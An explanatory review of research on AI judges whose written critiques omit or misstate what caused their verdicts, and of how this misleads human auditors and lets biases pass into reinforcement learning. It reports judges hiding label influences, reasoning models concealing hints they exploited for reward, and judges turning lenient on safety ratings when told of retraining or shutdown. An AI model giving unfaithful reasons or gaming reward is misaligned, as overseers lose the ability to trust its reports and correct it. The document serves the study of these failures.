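# When an AI judge's critique does not give the real reason for its verdict: effects on human oversight and on reinforcement learning

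## How AI judges produce critiques and verdicts, and who relies on each

In AI research, a judge is an AI model that evaluates the output of another model. Developers use judges where no answer key exists, as with medical advice, essays or summaries, and where paying people to read every output would cost too much. A judge usually returns a final verdict, which is a score or a choice between two answers, and a critique, which is the text in which it gives its reasons. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) treat the two as separate outputs and say the explanation lets users understand how the model reached its decision.

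That benefit depends on the critique giving the real reason for the verdict. A critique is unfaithful when it omits or misstates what caused the verdict, even if it sounds plausible. An unfaithful critique can mislead an auditor, a person who reads the judge's critiques to decide whether to trust its verdicts. Developers also increasingly use judges' verdicts in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. This training doesn't use the critiques, so a bias they omit can keep shaping the model.

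### An example

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." One judge, which the researchers had trained on a dataset of preferences, wrote that A lacks depth but that B lists three species when the user wanted two, and it chose A. The same underlying model without that training assessed the answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, credited B with more detail, and chose B.

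Each critique fits its verdict and reads like ordinary reasoning, but neither shows what caused the verdict. Answer B is also longer, and a judge that simply favored longer answers would reach the same verdict, quite possibly with the same praise of detail.

### Formats

The ocean example is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and rates it. Li and colleagues warn that the two methods do not always agree. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when comparing them directly. A common variant of single-answer scoring uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and asks the judge for a true-or-false verdict on each criterion.

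Judges also differ in the order of their output. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reproduces a typical critique-first prompt, under which the judge writes a short explanation and then rates the response with a whole number from 1 to 9. Verdict-first judges give the verdict and then explain it, and some judges give no critique. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so a critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first. A critique written afterwards may still describe the cause of the verdict correctly.

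Critique-first prompting became popular partly because it can make verdicts more accurate. Mahan and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with no extra training as a judge, reason before choosing and took the majority of 32 samples. It agreed with one dataset's preference labels 67.75% of the time, compared with 52.25% when it chose directly. Newer evidence is more mixed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions with each format. Verdict-first judges gave the best average result in 12 of 16 settings, though many of the gaps were no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict.

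### Training on a judge's verdicts

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that tells the training algorithm how good an answer was. An older kind of reward model produces only that number. A generative reward model is a judge that writes reasons and then a verdict, which serves as the reward. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how a fixed parsing rule extracts the verdict from the judge's text. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports using a generative reward model to train DeepSeek-V4 on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

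In each step of the training loop, the model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt, and the judge scores the answer. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of prompts.

One widely used algorithm for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to six of eight answers, 0.6 to one and 0 to the last. The average is 0.675, so the policy moves toward the six and away from the other two. If all eight had received 0.8, the policy would have learned nothing from the judge on that prompt.

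Because only relative scores count, even a small bias in the judge can have an effect. An answer with an irrelevant feature that the judge favors only has to score slightly higher than the other answers in its group. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores within the group, so a small difference can have a significant effect when the scores are otherwise close.

### What training uses and what auditors read

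This calculation does not use the critique. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, for example, the reward is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marked as true. Two judges that gave identical verdicts would produce identical policies, even if one wrote careful reasons and the other wrote nonsense. A critique written before the verdict may influence it, but the training algorithm receives only the verdict.

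Auditors, by contrast, rely heavily on the critique, because a bare score of 7 or the letter A doesn't show whether the judge weighed the facts or the formatting. They can also read the answers themselves, compare verdicts with those of experts, or run the judge again on altered inputs. But all of these take longer than reading the critique, and auditors may not be able to assess long or technical answers themselves.

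A judge might favor answers with a confident tone but write critiques about accuracy. Training then rewards the policy for sounding confident, so its answers will tend to become more confident in tone. The auditor reads critiques about accuracy and finds nothing wrong. Neither process corrects the other, because the auditor does not see what the policy is learning from and the training algorithm does not penalize misleading critiques.

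A judge's own training also often fails to make its critique match the real reason for its verdict. Lai and colleagues observe that developers usually train and test generative reward models on verdict labels alone. A judge that reaches the labeled verdict earns full credit whatever reasons it gives.

### Faithful, sound and consistent

A critique can give "good reasons" in at least three senses, which are often confused. It is faithful if it names what caused the verdict. It is sound if its reasons are good reasons for the judge's preference or score. It is consistent if, taken at face value, it supports the verdict.

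A critique can be faithful without being sound, as in an example from Lai and colleagues. A user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A offers sympathy and a few suggestions in a bulleted list. Response B describes public speaking anxiety as a physiological response and recommends more practice. The judge chooses A because bullet points make the advice easy to scan. The reference judgment also favors A, but for its empathy. If the bullet points decided the verdict, the judge's critique is faithful and consistent but not sound, because layout is a poor reason for choosing between two replies to someone in distress.

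Suppose the bullet points decided the verdict again, but the judge wrote about empathy instead. This critique is sound and consistent but unfaithful, and it would pass a comparison with the reference judgment. The original critique gave a bad reason, but it is more useful to an auditor because it exposes a preference for lists that a policy could exploit. The critique about empathy hides that preference, and the reward is the same in both cases.

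A judge's verdict can contradict its critique even when the reasoning in the critique is sound. One criterion in the judge prompt that Zhang and colleagues used requires the answer to state that oral iron supplements can cause unpleasant gastrointestinal effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". The prompt explains that an answer mentioning only cramps would still qualify. A judge could note that an answer mentions cramps, correctly conclude that it meets the criterion, and then return "false".

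Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites earlier work finding that language models' explanations, like people's, tend to name only some of the causes. No critique could list everything that affected a verdict. An omission matters to an auditor when the missing factor changed the verdict and should not have. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) apply this standard to judges and call an explanation "rationalized" only if it persuades human readers but cites features that did not cause the decision.

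### Why contradictions are easier to catch

A careful reader can tell from the text alone when a critique doesn't support its verdict. Zhang and colleagues automated this check by giving a separate model the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and asking whether the critique supported the verdict. A contradiction also suggests that the critique is unfaithful, because a critique that argues for a different verdict has usually left out whatever produced the actual one.

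If an unfaithful critique fits its verdict, readers can't tell from the text alone that it is unfaithful. Detecting this requires checking what the judge would have decided without the suspected cause. Formal tests do this by changing the input and running the judge again.

High consistency between a critique and its verdict is only weak evidence that the critique gives the real reason for the verdict. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, critiques were more consistent in seven of eight settings when the judge wrote the verdict first than when it wrote the critique first. But a critique written after the verdict cannot have contributed to it, and the model can simply produce reasons that fit. A developer who discards contradictory critiques will therefore remove some real errors but keep the coherent, unfaithful critiques.

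### Origins of the problem

Model-written critiques began as an aid to human judgment. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) proposed them as a way to help people supervise models on tasks too difficult to evaluate unaided, and found that they helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. There, a person read the critique and then decided. A generative reward model also makes the decision, and any person involved checks it afterwards. The 2022 paper's measurements also suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques.

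Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that the reasons a model gives can be misleading. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts and found that these systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning.

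In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models are more open about such influences, as many had hoped. Reinforcement learning has taught these models to think at length before answering. The study inserted six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so length was not a sign of faithfulness. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. Exploiting hints this way is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

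Some models acknowledge hints more often. Young ran the same six kinds of hints on 12 models with downloadable weights, over 498 questions, and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The measured rate also depends on how responses are classified. In related work by Young, three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points. Reasoning that omits an influence may still be worth monitoring. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argued that such text can reveal a good deal about unsafe behavior even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation.

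All of this evidence comes from models answering questions, not from judges grading answers. Judges may behave similarly, since they too must choose among options and explain their choice, but they need tests of their own. Young's keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only about 28.6% of the answers shown to users. Young interprets the gap as models recognizing the hint and suppressing it. A keyword count cannot establish that, and thinking text is usually longer, which leaves more room for a match. But a critique, like those answers, is written for a reader. If judges behave the same way, an auditor who sees only the critique is less likely to find the real influence acknowledged than one who also sees the thinking text.

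## How to test whether a critique states the real basis of a verdict

### Why reading is not enough

An unfaithful critique can be word for word the same as a faithful one. Two judges might both write "Response A is more accurate" even though one chose A for its accuracy and the other for its length. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe faithfulness as a relation between the written reasoning and the model's computation, not a property of the writing alone.

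*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings of critiques therefore measure plausibility.

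Even a critique that helps people make better decisions may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its outputs.

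### Changing one cue

Experimenters can hold the answers fixed and change one cue that should not affect the verdict. If the verdict changes, they check whether the critique mentions the cue.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of an application that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one version, treating the applicant's debt as insurmountable, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither response cited religion. Each response would look reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

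Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, apply this method to judges. Their prompt shows a question and two responses, followed by a sentence about each response, such as a statement that a human expert wrote Response 1. The researchers then swap the labels and run the judge again with the responses in the same order. A habit of favoring the first response therefore cannot explain a changed verdict. They calculate two measures:

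- The verdict shift rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the labels are swapped.
- The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of critiques that explicitly mention the cue.

A high verdict shift rate with a low cue acknowledgment rate suggests that the cue affects verdicts and the critiques leave it out.

Verdicts can also change for trivial reasons, so the shift rate needs a baseline. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked models whether the facts of a case violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Across five models, replacing the article with another changed 31.0% to 58.6% of verdicts, while rewording the question without changing the article or facts changed 13.8% to 23.3%. Marioriyad and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next word. This largely removes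 random variation between runs, but not sensitivity to wording.

### Gross and net shifts

Marioriyad and colleagues use "verdict shift rate" for two different quantities. They define it as the proportion of judgments that change, but their table captions describe the difference in how often the judge picks the first response under one labeling versus the other. Some values in the tables are negative, which is impossible for a proportion.

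In a hypothetical test, a researcher gives an AI judge 100 pairs of responses, labeling one response in each pair "expert" and the other "unknown source". The researcher gives Response 1 the "expert" label in the first run and swaps the labels in the second.

| Judge's choices | Pairs | Picks of Response 1, first run | Picks of Response 1, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "expert" response both times | 20 | 20 | 0 |
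| The "unknown source" response both times | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Response 1 both times | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Response 2 both times | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 |

The verdict flipped toward the expert label on 20 pairs and away from it on 10, so 30% of verdicts changed (the gross shift). The judge picked Response 1 on 60 pairs in the first run and 50 in the second, so the net shift is only 10 percentage points.

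The net shift, ignoring its sign, cannot exceed the gross shift, so the tabulated figures are minimums for the share of verdicts that changed. A net shift of zero could mean that no verdicts changed or that many changed in opposite directions. Such cancellation may be noise, but it can also hide a real effect. For instance, a judge might prefer older answers to questions about poetry and newer answers to questions about software.

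Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found a large gap of this kind when they reversed the order of the two responses. One judge, Qwen3-32B, had an average position score of -0.01 on a scale from -1 to +1, so it favored neither position overall. Yet it kept only 68.1% of its verdicts after the reversal. Some of these changes were probably random, because the judge ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the researchers collected only one output per prompt.

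An auditor deciding whether to trust individual verdicts needs the gross shift. The net shift is a better guide to what a policy could exploit. If the judge consistently prefers a feature, the policy is rewarded for adding it, whereas flips in both directions mostly add noise to the reward.

The gross shift also affects how strong the evidence for a net shift is. If the expert label had no consistent effect, 30 changed verdicts would still split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about 10% of the time. If only 10 verdicts had changed, all toward the expert label, the net shift would again be 10 points, but a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether significantly more verdicts flip in one direction than in the other.

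### Which mentions count

The cue acknowledgment rate also depends on which critiques the researchers include. Marioriyad and colleagues average over all critiques, under both labelings. Arcuschin and colleagues look only at pairs on which the decision flipped, since the other pairs provide no evidence that the cue influenced the decision.

The share of critiques that mention the label can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated over all pairs or only those whose verdict flipped. The 100 pairs in the example produce 200 critiques, of which 60 come from the 30 pairs that flipped. If 20 critiques mention the label, the overall rate is 10%, but the rate among flipped pairs could be anywhere from zero to one third, depending on how many of the 20 come from those pairs. The rate among flipped pairs is more informative because failing to mention the label is a fault only where the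 label affected the verdict.

Even this narrower rate can miss some influence, because a label may strengthen or weaken a judge's preference without reversing it. Researchers could look for such effects by asking the judge for scores instead of a choice, or by measuring how likely it was to give each verdict.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a mention. Arcuschin and colleagues count a response that dismisses information from the input as "not a factor", but not one that merely repeats it. Under that rule, a judge could write that it had ignored the expert label, follow the label anyway, and still get credit for acknowledging it. The auditor would learn that the label was there, but the critique would misstate its effect on the verdict.

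Automated detection adds errors. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a language model to detect whether other models' reasoning mentioned a hint. It agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When mentions are rare, a detector can be right most of the time by always answering "no".

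Mentioning a cue does not prove that the judge used it. In one of Marioriyad and colleagues' tests, two judges mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of critiques, but their verdicts shifted by a net 0 and -3 points, respectively. This suggests that the ethnicity label had little effect, although flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Sadhu and colleagues found a similar gap for reasons that should affect the verdict. They instructed models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, and the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. But in a task about US court decisions, replacing the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 21.7% of verdicts. The models may have relied on the surrounding text, which stayed the same. Either way, naming the case was weak evidence that the verdict depended on it.

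### Cue invariance

Tapwal and colleagues turn the same kind of experiment into a standard for judges, which they call cue invariance. Let X be the texts under evaluation, C the cues, r the judge's verdict and e its explanation. Verdicts are cue-invariant if

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X).

In words, once the texts are fixed, the cues do not change the probability of any verdict. Explanations are cue-invariant if

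E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X],

where E denotes an average and φ is some measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label. The explanation may vary from run to run, but the cues must not change the average value of this property.

In the experiments, judges compare two summaries of a document. The labels attribute one summary to a large language model and the other to older software that extracts sentences from the source. There are five conditions:

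- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- True label: the judge sees the correct labels.
- Flipped label: the two labels trade places.
- Placebo badge: the judge sees a credible-looking badge that carries no information about quality.
- Late reveal: the judge gives a verdict with flipped labels, then sees the true labels and may revise its verdict.

The blind condition is the baseline. The flipped labels are needed because language models often do write better summaries than the older software, so a preference for the summary correctly labeled "language model" could reflect its quality. To better separate the label's effect from that of quality, the researchers ran most of their experiments on pairs of summaries that one language model had written as paraphrases of each other. Even the "true" labels on those pairs are partly fictional, but there is little difference in content to justify a preference.

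The verdict shift rate misses cases where a label changes the judge's reasons but not its verdict. To cover these cases, Tapwal and colleagues' second equation measures how much the wording of the judge's explanation changes when the labels are flipped, using only pairs on which the verdict stays the same.

Marioriyad and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. It is not sufficient because a judge that always picks the longer answer and praises its accuracy would pass every label test. Whether it is necessary depends on what "reliable" means. If an expert label changes a judge's verdict and the critique says so, the judge fails both equations, but its critique is faithful. They allow for this case, because their ideal judge either ignores the cue or attributes the changed verdict to it.

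### A formula that faithful critiques can violate

Before introducing cue invariance, Tapwal and colleagues give a more direct formula for faithfulness:

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X).

X stands for the features of the texts that are relevant to the verdict. The equation requires that, given X, the explanation does not change the probability of any verdict. If the decision was based only on X, its explanation should add no information beyond X. If a hidden label shaped both the verdict and the explanation, the explanation would contain information about the label and the equation would fail.

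The equation can also fail when the critique does guide the verdict. Suppose a judge writes its critique first and its output varies between runs. Answer B contains a subtle arithmetic error. In half the runs, the judge identifies the error in its critique and chooses A. In the other half, it misses the error and chooses B. The probability of choosing A is 0.5 given the texts alone and 1 given a critique that points out the error, so the two sides of the equation differ even though the critique states why the judge chose A.

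A fabricated critique can also satisfy the equation. Suppose another judge is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same prompt. It chooses A because A is longer, but writes that A is more accurate. The probability of choosing A is 1 with or without the critique, so the equation holds. Any deterministic judge satisfies the equation when its prompt is fixed, whatever its critique says.

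Written reasoning can affect a model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava gave models a hint about the answer to a question, collected reasoning that did not mention the hint, and inserted that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely in many of their settings. This result does not establish whether critiques affect judges' verdicts in the same way.

The flaw does not undermine Tapwal and colleagues' experiments, because they measure cue invariance instead of testing the formula directly. The researchers consider the formula too hard to verify directly because nobody can observe or control all the relevant evidence.

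### Predicting the verdict from the critique

Another test is whether a reader can work out the verdict from the critique. In the version Jacovi and Goldberg describe, called forward simulation, people predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation. A stricter version hides the input, so readers cannot simply judge the answers themselves.

Mikhailov and colleagues ran the stricter version on critiques in English, Norwegian and Urdu. Annotators saw neither the instruction nor the two responses. For each of 390 critiques, they chose one of four answers: it favored A, it favored B, it called a tie, or "Can't tell". Two annotators reading the same critique agreed 92% of the time.

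The test can catch critiques that contradict their verdicts, because readers will predict the wrong verdicts from them. Annotators flagged reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8% of the critiques here. The test also catches critiques too vague to support any verdict.

Testing whether readers can predict a verdict from its critique does not catch plausible rationalization. If a judge prefers long answers but writes about accuracy, readers can still easily predict its verdicts from its critiques. In the study, when a judge's verdict disagreed with the human preference label, annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of critiques and the human-preferred one from only 2%. They did about as well when the verdict matched the human label, at 84.7%. A verdict can therefore be easy to predict from its critique and still be wrong, and neither its predictability nor its correctness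 shows what caused it.

A critique may also give the verdict away by stating it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) groups explanations by whether they reveal the output on their own, then measures how much they improve predictions within each group. Mikhailov and colleagues instead removed explicit statements of preference and had an automated classifier infer the verdict from the remaining text. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the classifier inferred the judge's choice 59.0% of the time and the human choice 22.5%. The remaining text still mostly supported the judge's verdict, which shows that the stated reasons fit the verdict but not that the judge relied on them.

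*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports evidence that a language model used in place of human readers can bypass the explanation and rely on what it already knows about the task. Hiding the category names reduces this problem but creates another shortcut, since an "explanation" that only named the predicted category then outscored every real explanation method in the study.

The test becomes more useful when readers must predict what the judge will do on an altered input. If the critique convinces a reader that accuracy decided the verdict, the reader should predict that swapping the expert label will not change the verdict. If the verdict does change, the critique has misled the reader. But this version requires running the judge again with the label swapped, so it no longer tests the text alone.

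### Silence and untested cues

When a critique omits a cue that changed the verdict, it is open to dispute whether the critique is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that it may just be incomplete, because a short text cannot describe everything in the model's computation. They sampled many responses to each question and examined those that had switched to the hinted answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 such responses. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of symbols, sampling more responses did little to raise that chance for most models.

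This is a fair objection to calling an explanation false whenever it omits a cue. But an auditor, who usually reads one critique per verdict, still does not learn which cue tipped the decision. Examining the judge's internal activations may help determine its reasons.

Cue tests also cover only the cues that someone thought to change. Arcuschin and colleagues widen the search by having a language model read sample inputs and propose features that might affect decisions. To check the method against known answers, they instructed a model to favor or penalize particular features, either secretly or openly. Their procedure detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all of the open ones. But the researchers had supplied those features, and in ordinary use, a bias that neither a person nor the model proposes goes untested.

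Some features are also hard to change in isolation. Swapping a label leaves the answers untouched, but making an answer longer usually changes its content, and making it sound more confident may change what it claims. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model check whether their edits changed anything besides the intended feature, and removed 42% of the candidate features as a result. A judge may also cite something related to the real cause instead of the cause itself. It might praise an answer's "professional tone" when the expert label decided the verdict, and a search for mentions of expertise could miss the connection.

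## Cues that change verdicts and go unmentioned in critiques

By late 2026, researchers had run cue tests on judges ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 4.7. Some labels changed most of a judge's verdicts without being mentioned in any critique, while others had almost no effect. The studies that counted how often critiques mentioned the cues mostly used judges that are now old.

### Labels about authors and dates

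Marioriyad and colleagues published the most detailed results in February 2026. They used 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit posts that explain topics in simple language, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Six judges compared each pair under six kinds of invented label: the text's source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown), its date (1950 or 2025), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

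The prompt told judges to consider correctness and clarity but did not tell them to ignore the labels. It listed the choice before a brief reason, so the judges presumably wrote their reasons after choosing.

The table shows the results for stories. Each shift is the net change, in percentage points, toward the story labeled "2025", "human" or "educated". Each percentage is the share of critiques that mentioned the label.

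| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentions | Human or AI: shift | Human or AI: mentions | Education: shift | Education: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

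Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when that story was labeled 2025 than when it was labeled 1950. At least 71 of its 100 verdicts therefore changed with the dates, yet none of its 200 critiques mentioned them.

Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 26 of its 200 critiques of stories (13%). But its verdict changed in at least 74 pairs, which account for at least 148 critiques. Even if all 26 mentions were in those critiques, at least 82% of the critiques that should have mentioned education did not.

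On factual answers, two judges mentioned the labels more often. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of critiques, and its verdicts shifted by 32 points. Gemma 3 mentioned it in 46%, and its verdicts shifted by 37 points. They mentioned education more often than the date, in 76% and 58% of critiques respectively. These averages cover all pairs, including those where the label did not change the verdict. The other four judges never mentioned the date on factual answers, although GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 points and Llama 3's by 37.

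Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that open-weight models acknowledge cues more often than closed ones. This pattern comes mainly from Gemma and Qwen, since Llama, also open-weight, mentioned education in only 7% of its critiques of factual answers. Gemma and Qwen also mentioned labels far less often when judging stories, so how often a judge mentions cues on one task is a poor guide to how often it will on another.

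Gender and ethnicity labels had small effects with no consistent direction. Net shifts for gender ranged from about 6 points toward women to 4 points toward men, and no critique mentioned gender. Age had a clearer effect. On stories, GPT-4o shifted by 8 points toward older authors and Claude 3 Haiku by 29, and no judge mentioned age.

The researchers also describe a ranking of sources, with experts first, then humans, language models and unknown sources. The evidence is stronger for the top of this ranking than for the bottom. On factual answers, GPT-4o shifted 18 points toward an expert over an unknown source, and 7 points toward a human over an unknown source. But the preference for a language model over an unknown source was only 2 to 4 points in the two judges with published figures, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

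*The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found the same pattern. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with source and date labels on the same two datasets. Both judges favored texts labeled as new, and their critiques almost never mentioned the labels.

### Critiques that change when the verdict does not

A label can also change the reasons a judge gives without changing its verdict. Suppose a judge prefers a summary for its "clear structure" when it sees no labels, but for its "sophisticated language" when a label attributes the summary to a language model. An auditor who read both critiques would form two different ideas of what the judge values, and at least one would be wrong or incomplete.

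In May 2026, Tapwal and colleagues looked for this effect in five small judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, they scored how much the explanation changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximally different). They report values of about 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations.

These figures are hard to take at face value. Under the paper's formula, unrelated texts would score around 0.5, so two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should score well below that. The figures would make more sense as the paper's second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. Even then, some explanations could have been reworded simply because the prompt had changed.

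Another measure tested whether the explanations moved toward the label the cue favored. An explanation scored 1 if its wording was closer to a description of that label, 0 if it was closer to a description of the opposite label, and 0.5 for a tie. Mistral-7B averaged about 0.43, Llama-3.1-8B 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three judges about 0.10 or less. These averages are all below 0.5, so they do not show explanations leaning toward the favored label. The study therefore provides some evidence that labels change critiques, but little about how.

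The verdicts are also hard to interpret. The table shows how often each judge, using an ordinary prompt, chose summary 1 across 1,000 comparisons of two paraphrases by the same language model.

| Judge | No labels | "Language model" label on summary 1 | "Language model" label on summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
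| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All five judges still mostly chose summary 1 when the "language model" label moved to summary 2, so they were not simply favoring that label. Moving it changed Gemma's choices by 20 points and Llama's by 10, and had no net effect on the other three. Adding labels clearly affected verdicts, but the cause is unclear, because the researchers say they randomized the order of the summaries.

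### Recording evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support each note. It gives no verdict at this stage and cannot edit the notes later. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, and the combined scores determine the verdict.

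With this procedure, labels had almost no effect. Gemma declared 937 ties in 1,000 comparisons without labels, 925 with the "language model" label on summary 1, and 923 with it on summary 2. It split its remaining choices almost evenly. The other four judges were similarly stable.

The order of the steps seems to matter. When the researchers only asked judges to consider the same four criteria before deciding, the correct labels moved verdicts toward the favored summary by 55 to 71 points, compared with 29 to 51 points under the ordinary prompt. Naming the criteria may have given the judges more ways to justify a preference that came from the label.

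The remedy worked largely by making judges declare ties, which they did in about 82% to 94% of comparisons. A tie was usually the right answer here. Of 100 pairs checked by two people, one called 94 ties and the other 92, whereas judges using the ordinary prompt never declared one. But a judge that always declared a tie would also resist every label, yet be useless for choosing between answers. Because the label tests used near-equivalent summaries, they do not show whether the procedure can resist a misleading label and still identify the better of two clearly different answers.

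Changing the summaries themselves also had little effect on verdicts under the procedure. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts moved toward it by at most 2 points, compared with 4 to 11 points under the ordinary prompt. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar results. These tests are more relevant to training, because a developer can hide labels from a judge but can't hide an answer's length or tone.

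Locked notes can still be unfaithful. The prompt displayed the labels while the judge wrote its notes, so a label could influence which passages the judge quoted. An auditor can check the quotations against the source, but can't see which other passages the judge passed over.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will lead to

Cues can also concern the evaluation itself. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether judges change their safety verdicts when they learn what will happen to the model under evaluation. The three judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They rated 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from clearly safe answers and refusals to subtly harmful and openly dangerous answers.

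Each judge rated every response under four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments in total. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The other three stated, respectively, that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, and that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

The largest shift on the two safety datasets came from DeepSeek-R1 on subtly harmful answers. It rated 33.1% of them unsafe with no stated consequences and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment, a drop of 9.8 points. The drop was 7.1 points under the threat of retraining and 2.3 points under the threat of shutdown. The researchers had expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter, because approving a harmful model for millions of users would be a serious mistake.

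On average, all three prompts made judges about 3 points more lenient. Threats and rewards had such similar effects that the judges were probably not trying to protect the other model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has given models a general tendency to avoid conflict. The extra text itself might also have caused the shift. Each prompt added a passage headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and the study did not test a similar passage that mentioned no consequences.

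The leniency was also less general than the averages suggest. On HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content, judges became more lenient in 30 of 36 combinations of judge, response type and prompt, and stricter in 3. On WildGuard, a set of real-world adversarial prompts, they became more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13. The leniency was sometimes correct. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly rated 10.0% of the safe HarmBench answers as unsafe without stated consequences, and 7.3% with them.

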